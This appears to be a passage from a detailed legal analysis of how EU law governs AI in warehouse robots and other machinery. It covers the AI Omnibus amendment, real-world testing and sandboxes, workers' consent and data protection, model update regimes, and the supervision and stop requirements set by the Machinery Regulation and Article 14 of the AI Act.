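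The European Parliament accepted the argument about duplication and adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, describes the change as removing overlapping AI requirements for machinery while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety.

The unions replied that the overlap had already been resolved. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued this the day after the deal in *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), calling the move unnecessary and warning that it would fragment the EU's safety rules. The trade union federation industriAll Europe had written to Parliament's rapporteur two days earlier. In *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), it asked for a binding clause against any reduction in worker protection, an assessment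 of the effects on worker safety, and evidence that the existing rules were a disproportionate burden.

The unions are largely right about conformity assessment. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer of a Section A product checks the AI requirements as part of the assessment that the product law already prescribes. The Act also lets companies merge its risk management and quality management with their existing systems. The amendment is inconsistent on this point. According to recital 37, the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", yet recital 42 justifies the removal of machinery by a possible overlap, without giving figures. The €600,000 is a lobby group's estimate of the maximum cost. Companies will still face part of this cost when the delegated acts introduce the corresponding requirements, because the removal saves only the cost of duplicate work.

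Industry's better argument is that a single law for machines saves the organisations around the manufacturer some work. Notified bodies under a Section A law have to apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by January 2028, and the two laws use different terms and different families of standards. But it is doubtful that a single law reduces the total work, since the Commission and the standards bodies now have to produce a machinery version of rules they were already writing.

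The final text partly meets industriAll Europe's first request. It has no clause against a reduction in protection, but the Commission's duty to ensure a consistent level of protection comes close to one. In a later statement, industriAll Europe predicted fragmented enforcement and an uneven playing field across Europe. Such differences are unlikely in the requirements themselves, because the delegated acts will have the same wording in every Member State. They are more plausible in penalties and employers' duties, which depend on national law.

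### Is there a two-year gap?

In an August 2026 article in Social Europe, the ETUC described a "two-year limbo" for workers between the amendment and August 2028. It wrote that the AI Act's obligations no longer apply to AI safety components in machinery, and that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

Judging by the dates, the move did not create this gap. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products had not yet started to apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, and the same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all product sectors. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the forklift or picking robot would have had to meet them from the same day as under the delegated acts. The postponement delayed these protections by a year for workers, as it did for users of lifts and medical devices.

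The Machinery Regulation also contains more protection than the ETUC suggests. From 20 January 2027, its rules for self-evolving safety functions require an assessment by a notified body and a control system that can record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. For about eighteen months, makers of learning machines will therefore have more AI-specific duties than makers of lifts with AI in them. These rules protect less than the AI Act because they include no detailed requirements on training data, for example, and on the narrow reading do not cover frozen models.

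The ETUC illustrates its concern with a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. No warning explains the failure, and the driver and the safety representative have no record to help them investigate it. The example is good, but the July amendment is not the main cause of the problem. The ETUC worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes. However, a frozen braking system that comes with an ordinary forklift was probably never high-risk, because third-party assessment is not compulsory for it. IndustriAll Europe identified this obstacle more precisely when it complained that lawmakers had cut the machinery categories with compulsory outside assessment from 25 to six in 2023. Even the recording rule would only partly help the driver, because the data serve to prove conformity to the authorities and the rule gives workers no right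 to them.

The real risk is that the Commission will act late. If machinery were still in Section A, the requirements would take effect on 2 August 2028 without any further decision. In Section B, they take effect only if the Commission adopts the delegated acts and neither Parliament nor the Council objects. The amendment has no fallback that would restore the AI Act's requirements in the meantime. Delay is a realistic possibility. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due by February 2026 and are apparently still a draft. In 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by missing a 2013 deadline for delegated acts on endocrine disruptors, and the first criteria did not appear until 2017. The ETUC's demand for a timetable with milestones is therefore reasonable, although its account of the gap is not quite right.

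According to the Social Europe article, the Commission has already started work on amending the Machinery Regulation, but EUROGIP's explainer from the same month still referred to the delegated acts as future measures. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed draft text, public consultation or request for AI standards specific to machinery. This does not rule them out, since the Commission normally discusses drafts with national experts before publishing them. The amendment obliges the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together "without undue delay". According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the consultation on the Commission's draft classification guidelines was extended to 23 July 2026. Its outcome matters because the delegated acts will cover only the systems that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk.

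The Commission can adopt the delegated acts early, which would give manufacturers time to prepare. Applying them early would be harder, because Article 6(1) does not apply until 2 August 2028.

The gap would be wider if the Machinery Regulation's own AI rules were also delayed. Several industry associations asked for this in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They wanted to delay the compulsory outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to machinery law had covered the subject. They also wanted to delay the rules on protection against corruption and on logging software versions until 11 December 2027. The ETUC strongly opposed the request. The July amendment did not grant the request. It changed only Articles 8, 20 and 47 of the Machinery Regulation and kept the January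 2027 start date.

### A robot that also manages workers

Suppose the picking robots record how quickly each human picker clears an aisle, and their software uses these records to decide who gets the next heavy order. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A robot that sends each crate to the nearest free picker probably falls outside these categories, because the choice does not depend on how that person behaves. The requirements for systems in these categories apply from 2 December 2027, eight months before those for AI in products, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

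If the software that manages the workers is a separate AI system, it is high-risk under Annex III and the AI Act applies to it directly. The employer then has the duties in Article 26 for that software, but not for the robot's detector. The Act also applies directly if the robot has a single AI system that is not high-risk under Article 6(1), because Article 2(2) restricts the Act only for systems that are. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* warns that AI in machines can affect the pace of work, the allocation of tasks and monitoring, and that these effects are harder to address if providers present the AI as optimisation or efficiency. That label can help a provider argue that its system is not a safety component, but Annex III has no exception for optimisation.

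The law is unsettled for a single AI system that does both jobs, such as a model that uses the same cameras to stop the robot for people and to time them. On a literal reading, Article 2(2) removes this system from the Act's high-risk rules altogether, because Article 6(1) classifies it as high-risk and it is in a Section B product. For such systems, "only" the articles listed in Article 2(2) apply, and Article 6(2), which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, is not listed.

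The better view is that Annex III still applies to the worker-management part. Article 2(2) refers only to high-risk systems under Article 6(1), and Article 6(2) creates a separate class. The delegated acts will contain health and safety requirements for AI in machines, so they would not cover worker evaluation. The literal reading would also give providers a reason to add a safety function to their monitoring software, because that could take the software out of the AI Act. No court has ruled on this, but a manufacturer can avoid the problem by keeping the two functions in separate systems.

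Even on that view, the July amendment creates a double assessment for the robot's manufacturer, even though it was meant to abolish them. Where a Section A product also falls under Annex III, the amendment requires the provider to follow the product law's assessment procedure, but it has no such rule for Section B. The manufacturer would need a notified body under the Machinery Regulation for the detection function and would also have to assess the same model itself under the AI Act for the management function.

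## How may a learning machine be developed and tested among workers?

The AI Act exempts almost all laboratory development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before an AI system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, such as a university's robot arm used only to study grasping. The Machinery Regulation has a similar exclusion for machines built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. Data protection and workplace safety laws still apply, so engineers who film each other to train a person detector are processing personal data, and their employer must keep them safe.

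The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the robot goes to a real workplace. It expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act defines such testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather data and check compliance. A mock aisle in the developer's own hall is a simulated environment, but three prototypes that fill customers' orders in Leipzig are being tested in real-world conditions, even if the pilot lasts only two weeks.

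Leaving the laboratory does not bring in the whole Act. The rules for the test depend on how the Act classifies the AI.

| AI on test in the warehouse | Testing rules in the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Software that ranks or manages the pickers (Annex III) | Article 60, or a sandbox |
| High-risk AI in the robot, such as a person detector that learns in use | Article 60a, through a national framework; a sandbox only after the delegated acts |
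| AI in the robot that is not high-risk, such as most grasping models | No special rules outside a sandbox |

A grasping model that could drop a box on someone can be tested among workers without the consent that the AI Act requires for testing a high-risk detector. Workplace safety law, machinery law and the GDPR still apply to the test.

### Sandboxes

In an AI regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the provider. Each Member State must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. The Commission's detailed rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, appeared in the Official Journal on 11 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law. Applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed so much that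 it needs a new assessment, according to *ΕΕ*, from the Greek business site Newmoney. Small firms do not pay for sandbox support.

Robots are in principle eligible for regulatory sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that sandboxes can accept physical products and supervise tests in real-world conditions. But for high-risk AI in machinery, the sandbox rules have to wait for the delegated acts, which may not apply before August 2028. For up to a year, national sandboxes could therefore accept the robot's grasping model but not its self-learning person detector, for which an authority's help would be more useful.

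A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith receives no administrative fines under the Act. It also gets an exit report, which notified bodies must take "positively into account". The report does not replace the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity, as the Czech standardisation agency noted in a survey for its planned sandbox, according to Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that national authorities will have unequal resources and that providers might choose the less strict sandboxes. The November rules should narrow the differences in procedure, but they cannot fix a shortage of engineers at a national authority.

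Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for AI that serves a substantial public interest in a listed field, such as public health or the safety of transport systems. Faster order picking is not on the list, so a company cannot rely on Article 59 to train warehouse robots on old security footage for that purpose.

Member States can also run sandboxes outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026 the Council agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes for all kinds of products. It calls for clear rules on participants' liability and procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's September proposal for this text, though not binding, could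 build a shared innovation culture. The recommendation has little legal effect for robots because it cannot release a manufacturer from the Machinery Regulation.

### Testing outside a sandbox

Article 60 covers real-world tests of Annex III systems and of AI in Section A products. The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, registers the test and waits for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test is automatically approved, unless national law rules this out. The picking robot's worker-management software can be tested under Article 60, but its person detector cannot, because machinery is now in Section B.

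The July amendment added Article 60a, which lets a Member State adopt its own framework for real-world tests of Section B products if it notifies the Commission of the framework first. According to Recital 27 of the amendment, this lets providers check their systems against requirements that the sector's own law will later incorporate. The testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. However, Article 60a depends on the classification in Article 6(1), which does not apply until August 2028, so a state that adopts a framework before then has to treat systems as high-risk in advance.

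Article 60a includes most of Article 60's conditions, as the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* shows. The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The provider and the employer must make an agreement on who does what. Article 60a is stricter than Article 60 on approval, because the authority must agree to the plan and its silence does not count as approval. But the provider does not have to register the test in the EU database, so a union or a journalist may not find out about it. Article 60a also omits the condition that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which makes sense for a robot because a collision cannot be reversed.

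A pilot must also comply with machinery law. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine enters service when someone first uses it for its intended purpose, and a prototype that fills customers' orders seems to meet that definition. If so, the prototype needs a CE mark before the pilot, even though the pilot is meant to produce evidence for the assessment that the mark requires. Article 60a(6) resolves this conflict only in part. The test must comply with the sector's law, but that law must not prevent the test "to the extent necessary" to carry it out. On the most sensible reading, the detector's missing certificate cannot block the pilot, but the rules on emergency stops and guards still apply in full, because complying with them does not prevent the test.

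### The consent of the pickers

People must give informed consent before taking part in a real-world test. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that testing without a sandbox can have consequences for individuals and so needs guarantees. Under Article 61, participants must learn the purpose, conditions and expected duration of the test. They may refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The provider must document the consent and give them a copy.

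The Act defines a "subject" as a person who participates in the test, but it does not specify whether a picker who works in the same aisle participates. If the test is of a person detector, the picker should count as a participant, because the test checks whether the robot detects that picker. It is harder to decide whether a truck driver who crosses the hall once a day participates.

Refusal is the practical problem, because if one of twelve pickers on a shift says no, the robots cannot enter an aisle while she is in it. The employer can move her to another aisle, but if she loses a productivity bonus as a result, the other eleven consents look less free. A better design is a separate zone that volunteers staff, with the same pay and equivalent work outside it. A picker's consent to a trial does not reduce the employer's safety duties, so the employer must still assess any robot before she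 works beside it.

### Supervision, stopping and liability

The provider and the employer must both oversee the test through people with the right qualifications, training and authority. The warehouse must therefore appoint a competent supervisor for the prototype, although Article 26 of the AI Act will not require one for the finished robot.

If a serious incident occurs during a test, the provider must report it and immediately reduce the risk. If the provider cannot reduce the risk immediately, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test and promptly recall the system. Serious incidents include death and serious harm to health. A minor injury such as a bruised shin probably does not count, and a near miss does not. Pilots exist largely to find these events, so a good testing plan will also require the provider to report them.

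The authority may inspect the site without warning. In an Article 60 test, it can also suspend or end the trial under Article 76, but Article 60a does not incorporate that provision. A national framework for robots therefore has to grant this power itself. In a sandbox, the authority can suspend testing temporarily or permanently if no effective mitigation is possible, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

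The provider is liable for damage during a test "under applicable Union and national liability law", which creates no new claim. There may also be a gap, because under the new Product Liability Directive a manufacturer escapes strict liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The AI Act treats a proper test as neither, although its definition mentions only Articles 57 and 60, apparently because the lawmakers forgot to add Article 60a. An injured picker may then have to prove fault or rely on workplace accident insurance. An authority could close much of this gap by making insurance for participants a condition of the plan.

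### Learning from the workers' data

Under the GDPR, using camera images to help a robot avoid people and keeping those images for development are separate purposes. Detecting a person, stopping the robot and discarding the image a second later interferes little with privacy, but storing the images for two years to train the next model interferes much more. Blurring faces helps, but a picker's height, gait and shift may still identify her to colleagues. Microphones for spoken commands also pick up conversations, and in Germany recording private speech without authorisation is a criminal offence.

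Consent is usually a weak legal basis for processing workers' data. It must be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fear of consequences. As an exception, the Board accepts consent when a film crew records in an office and employees who do not want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. A pilot in a volunteers' zone resembles that case, but permanent recording across the whole warehouse does not. Consent to take part in a test under the AI Act is separate from consent to data processing, so the employer cannot obtain both with one signature.

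Most companies will instead rely on legitimate interests. The company must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the workers' interests do not override it. The need for the data is often hard to show. If staged recordings with paid actors, simulated images or depth data without faces would train the detector nearly as well, the company does not need footage of its own pickers. Workers can also object on grounds relating to their situation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to state in the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. The Council has since agreed its position on simplifying data protection rules, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The ordinary test applies until the proposal becomes law.

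The company will almost certainly need to carry out a data protection impact assessment before the pilot starts. The GDPR requires one where processing is likely to create a high risk. The data protection authorities' guidelines list nine signs of high risk, and two are normally enough to require an assessment. Cameras on mobile robots show at least three, because they use new technology to systematically monitor people in a dependent position. In the assessment, the company describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before the pilot starts.

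Article 88 of the GDPR lets Member States add more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements. The Court of Justice held in December 2024 that these rules cannot lower the GDPR's standard. In that case, a German company had tested new personnel software with employees' real data, including salaries and private addresses, although its works agreement allowed only a few items for the trial. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who sued. The ruling shows that a trial does not excuse the use of workers' real data. The award was small, but each employee whose data a company misuses can make the same claim.

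In the best-known regulator's decision on automated warehouses, the French authority CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. The pickers' hand scanners logged each task, and the software used the logs to calculate indicators, such as pauses of more than ten minutes. CNIL accepted that the company needed scanner data in real time to manage stock and orders. It objected to some of the indicators, and to keeping every detail about every worker for 31 days when weekly totals would have been enough. Amazon challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, so CNIL's decision does not settle French law. A German court was more lenient in February 2023, when it overturned a ban on continuously collecting performance data at an Amazon warehouse near Hamburg. Neither case concerned training a model, but CNIL's reasoning also applies to training, because needing data in real time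 does not justify archiving it.

In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB stated that if a company trains a model on unlawfully processed data, authorities may order it to erase the data set and, in serious cases, the model. For a robot maker, that could mean replacing the software in every robot it has sold. A picker who withdraws from an Article 60a test can demand the deletion of her data. Her withdrawal does not affect "activities already carried out", so the maker can probably keep a model it has already trained on that data, unless personal data can be extracted from it.

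### Updating the model after the sale

After a successful pilot, the maker has to decide how the robot will keep learning. The three main options differ in how much of the robot's behaviour anyone can test before the robot works alongside people.

| Update regime | What the maker can test beforehand | What the supervisor can know | Way back after a bad change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | The exact version in use | Stable habits and known weaknesses | Not needed, but an old fault stays |
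| Periodic validated release | Each version, on the same cases as the last | What changed, and when | Reinstall the previous version |
| Continuous learning within fixed limits | The starting version and the limits, but not every later state | The limits, and any alarm when the robot reaches them | Restore a saved state and lose what it learned since |

Testing takes a lot of data. Suppose a detector must miss no more than one person in 10,000. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so the maker needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss to be reasonably confident. The maker does this once for a frozen model but has to repeat it for each version of a model that is updated periodically. Replaying recorded encounters reduces the work, but recordings don't capture how people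 would have reacted to the new version's movements. If the model learns continuously, the test result never applies to the model now running, because the parameters have changed since the first encounter.

The maker can still test the limits. Suppose a separate device that does not learn caps the robot at 1 metre per second. The brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second squared, so it stops within 0.8 seconds and 0.55 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.28 metres in that time. A fixed laser scanner that triggers at 1.83 metres, plus a margin for error, therefore stops the robot before contact, whatever the model has learned. But the robot could still behave badly within the limits, for example by learning to cut in front of pickers at full permitted speed because they step aside.

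Periodic validated release is better than a frozen model or continuous learning for functions that protect people. It lets the manufacturer correct faults, unlike a frozen model, and gives the supervisor a date and a list of changes. Continuous learning is easier to defend for functions such as route planning, as long as a fixed system keeps people safe. Learning outside the limits that the manufacturer assessed may count as a substantial modification.

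STRANDS, an EU-funded research project, tried this division of labour between 2013 and 2017. Its mobile robots worked among staff in a care hospital in Vienna and in a security company's offices in England. As they worked, they learned how long each route took at different times of day, and where and when people were likely to want their help. The safety arrangements were more conventional. The robots used sensors to steer around obstacles, had a contact bumper, and asked people nearby for help when they got stuck. The researchers reported 104 days of operation over four deployments, during which the robots travelled 116 kilometres by themselves and used their experience to improve their performance. These figures measure endurance rather than safety. The robots did light tasks such as patrolling and giving information, so the results are weak evidence of how a fleet of picking arms would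 perform during the Christmas peak.

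## What must the machine let its supervisor see and do?

A robot's supervisor can use only the information and controls that the manufacturer has built into it, however the robot learns. Mahler recounts that the European Parliament noted in 2017 that joint activity between people and robots should be based on the robot's predictability and directability. Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation contains design requirements for both, which apply from 20 January 2027. Article 14 of the AI Act contains further requirements for high-risk AI systems, but these will apply to robots only through the delegated acts due by August 2028. The old Machinery Directive assumes that a machine has a driver or an operator, and has no requirements for supervising a machine from a distance.

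### Safe design comes before supervision

Under the general principles of Annex III, the manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. It first determines the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates each risk from the severity of a possible injury and how likely it is. It then decides which risks need reducing, reduces them and assesses the result again. For a self-evolving machine, the assessment includes its intended evolution. If the software allows a robot to learn to pass people at 40 centimetres, the manufacturer has to assess that distance, even if the robot keeps 1.5 metres away when it leaves the factory. When machines work together, the manufacturer also assesses them as a group, because robots that learn to wait for one another at the same aisle end can block an escape route even if no single robot would.

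Section 1.1.2 requires the manufacturer first to eliminate hazards or minimise them by design, then to add protective measures such as guards, and only then to inform users about the remaining risks and any training they need. Supervision is not a separate step in this order, but other provisions imply that it comes late. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards and may not replace them. Foreseeable human errors during operation, such as a supervisor looking at the wrong screen, must not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer that knows its robot may hit someone at a blind corner therefore has to slow the robot down at corners before relying on a supervisor.

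Where applicable, users must also be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment and procedures they need. To test a person detector, the supervisor could push a dummy on wheels in front of the robot at the start of each shift. This test can reveal a dirty lens or a badly broken update, but it won't find a fault that occurs once in 10,000 encounters.

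### What the robot must communicate

Section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers to minimise the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. One principle, carried over from the old Directive, is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A supervision screen that works only if someone watches it for a whole shift is hard to reconcile with this principle. Section 1.7.1.1 also requires that the information needed to control a machine not overload the operator.

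The regulation extends these principles to machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Their interface must suit the foreseeable characteristics of the operators. If a warehouse hires temporary staff from six countries every December, for example, symbols will serve them better than sentences in German. Where relevant, the machine must also respond to people appropriately, such as through words or movements, and communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why" (Annex III).

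Showing what the robot is going to do is fairly easy. Its software computes a path a few seconds ahead, so a lamp can project the next two metres of it onto the floor, and the supervisor's screen can show the same line. Explaining why is harder. A route planner can report that someone has closed aisle 7, but there is no such simple reason when a trained model slows the robot down, and a short explanation may not match what the model computed. A supervisor who reads "person ahead" when the model in fact reacted to a shadow will trust the detector too much. Where the state of the art does not allow manufacturers to meet an objective, Annex III only requires them to come as close to it as possible.

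The duty to communicate planned actions covers only "operators", whom Annex III defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A supervisor who starts and stops robots from a screen fits this definition. A picker who works in the same aisle probably does not, even though the robot could hit her. Annex III calls her an "exposed person" while she is in a danger zone.

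Section 1.3.7 protects her better because it does not depend on who operates the machine. It requires manufacturers to prevent contact that leads to hazardous situations, and the psychological stress that interaction with the machine may cause. They must adapt these measures both to people and machines that share a space without collaborating and to those that interact. Mahler sees this as a move from isolating dangerous machines to making shared spaces safe. The section does not forbid all contact, so a padded arm that nudges someone's sleeve may comply.

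The rule on stress has no threshold or test method. If a robot comes up behind a picker at 1 metre per second and stops half a metre away, she may spend the rest of the shift looking over her shoulder, even though it did not touch her. A manufacturer could reduce this stress by having robots approach from the front, slow down earlier and make a quiet sound. To show compliance, it would probably have to ask workers in a pilot how they felt, because stress has no accepted limit like those for noise.

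### Limits, corrections and records

Section 1.2.1 has three rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. They also cover functions unrelated to safety, so they apply to a grasping model that keeps learning in use, even if the manufacturer does the assessment itself. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly, however, they do not apply to models that are frozen or updated periodically.

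The first rule is that the control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The usual way to guarantee this is to put a fixed program between the model and the motors. The model proposes a movement, and the program checks whether it belongs to a permitted set, such as movements in aisles 1 to 12 at up to 1 metre per second. If it does, the motors carry it out. Otherwise, the robot stops. Learning can change the model but not the permitted set. The task is harder to define than the space. If someone drops a crate in aisle 4, the manufacturer must have decided in advance whether a robot that picks items from shelves may also pick the crate up from the floor.

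For every control system, whether or not it learns, the manufacturer must also establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazardous situation. For example, a supervisor must not be able to raise the robot's speed limit to clear a backlog.

It must also be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine to maintain its inherent safety. Annex III does not define correction or specify who must be able to do it. Stopping the robot is probably not enough, because the fault returns when it restarts. Retraining the model takes days, and sending a new version requires a network connection that the robot may not have in a cold store. Restoring an earlier state stored on the robot comes closest to the wording, since a technician can do it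 on the spot. The manufacturer would have to keep at least one such state on the robot and make sure that learning can't overwrite it.

The machine must keep several kinds of record:

| Record | Which machines | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and data on interventions | All, where relevant | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines with some autonomy | One year after collection |
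| Evidence of changes to the installed software or its configuration | All, where relevant | No period given |

A machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. The supervisor should therefore be able to find out, for example, that robot 7 has been running version 9 since Monday. The decision data and the five-year log serve only to prove compliance to the authorities, but a manufacturer seems free to build a separate log that the employer can read.

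None of these records clearly covers the supervisor. The word "intervention" in the five-year rule could mean pressing the stop button, but it more likely means interfering with the software, as it does in section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on protection against corruption. The Commission's new guidance deals with the five-year log in the same chapter as that section, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. An investigator may therefore learn that the robot classified a person as a pillar, but not which alerts the supervisor saw or when the supervisor reacted.

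### The supervisory function of a mobile robot

The most detailed rules on supervision are in section 3.2.4 of Annex III and cover autonomous mobile machinery, which performs all its essential safety functions in its area without permanent interaction with an operator. They apply whether the machine's model is fixed or still learning, but they don't cover a stationary robot arm. The annex defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. The supervisor is the person responsible for this surveillance.

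"Where relevant", the machine must have a supervisory function. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its area, and alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, so the supervisor cannot use it to steer a robot around a spill or make it work faster. Someone who steers the machine by remote control is a "driver", for whom Annex III has other rules, such as an automatic stop if the driver loses control.

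The machine also has to perform its safety functions by itself when it carries out a supervisor's order. If the supervisor presses "start" while a picker is standing in front of the robot, the robot must not move. This protects pickers from mistakes by a supervisor who may be 200 metres away. But if the robot detects an obstacle that isn't there, the supervisor can't order it to ignore the obstacle, so someone has to walk over and look.

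The function may allow these actions, including stopping, only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this means a supervisor could not remotely stop a robot whose laser scanner had failed or whose camera image had frozen. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this. The condition makes sense for starting and moving a machine, but Annex III otherwise treats stopping as the safe response. For example, stop controls have priority over start controls, and the failure of a component of a protective device must itself stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting. A manufacturer should always let the supervisor stop the robot and apply the condition only to other orders.

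The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The robots therefore have to stop when the warehouse's wireless network fails, and the failure itself must not create a hazardous situation. It is less clear whether the function is active when the screen is on but the supervisor is at lunch. The definition refers to "non permanent surveillance", which suggests that a working connection with working alerts is enough. A manufacturer can also require the supervisor to confirm presence every few minutes, although workers tend to press such buttons out of habit. Annex III does not specify how many machines one person may supervise.

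If the same detector steers the robot and triggers the alerts, the supervisor will get no warning about a person the detector misses. The screen will show a robot working normally in an empty aisle. To properly meet the requirement on dangerous situations, the manufacturer needs a second source of information, such as a ceiling camera, a laser scanner that does not learn, or a program that compares the robot's speed at each corner with its speed last week.

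A nearby picker is often better placed than the supervisor to stop the robot. Machines generally need an emergency stop, with exceptions such as machines on which it would not reduce the risk. However, section 3.3.3 excludes the travelling function of mobile machines from these rules and gives the means of stopping to the "driver", whom an autonomous robot does not have. Read literally, the rules require an emergency stop for a picking robot's arm but not for its wheels, apparently a leftover from machines with drivers. A manufacturer should fit a button that stops both, since its risk assessment is unlikely to justify anything less.

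### Article 14 of the AI Act

The delegated acts must add rules modelled on Article 14. The July amendment left the article's wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. For example, a robot working alone behind a fence needs less supervision than the same robot working among pickers on a busy shift.

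The provider can build the measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. For example, a built-in measure might be a screen that highlights any robot running new software, and a measure left to the employer might be a rule that one person supervises no more than six robots. Read alone, paragraph 3 seems to let a provider leave all the measures to the deployer. Once the delegated acts put a version of paragraph 3 into Annex III, section 1.1.2 will also apply, and a manufacturer will have to reduce a risk by design before it asks the employer to manage the rest.

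Paragraph 4 lists five things that supervisors must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The high-risk AI system in a picking robot is often just the person detector, so the list has to make sense for a detector:

- They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. For a detector, that includes knowing that it performs worse on people who are kneeling, and noticing when it starts to miss more of them.
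- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act worries most about systems that advise people on decisions. A detector gives no advice, but its supervisor can come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the aisle is clear.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen draws a yellow box around a person, the supervisor has to know whether yellow means that the detector is unsure or that the person is far away.
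- They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A supervisor could take the robots out of an aisle where the detector performs badly.
- They must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Cutting the power does not achieve this if the gripper then drops a 12-kilogram box.

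The Spanish supervisory agency for AI (AESIA, 2025) sorts the list into two groups in its guide on human oversight, written with participants in a pilot sandbox. The first group is understanding and interpreting the system, and the other three items concern the supervisor's autonomy, meaning the freedom not to follow the system. The grouping is helpful because a manufacturer can provide the first group through a good screen and good training material, while the second also depends on how the employer reacts when someone stops the robots.

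### What "effectively overseen" leaves open

The Act does not define "effectively", but its text supports a standard stricter than providing the right screen and buttons for a trained person to use, and less strict than showing that supervisors do prevent harm. Paragraph 1 requires that people "can" oversee the system, and paragraph 2 sets an aim, so neither requires a particular result. However, the word "effectively" must add something to "overseen", and supervision has to work while the system is in use, including under foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer should therefore be able to show that an ordinary trained supervisor, with the number of robots and the interruptions that the instructions allow, has a realistic chance of noticing a fault and acting on it.

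Even on that reading, the Act does not specify how many robots one person may watch, how quickly that person must notice a fault, or how many faults may go unnoticed. Suppose each of twelve robots raises two alerts an hour and the supervisor needs two minutes for each. The supervisor then spends 48 minutes of every hour on alerts, and most new alerts arrive while an earlier one is still open. Article 14 does not indicate whether that is too much work for one person. A better screen that cut the time to one minute per alert would reduce the load to 24 minutes, the same reduction as halving the number of robots.

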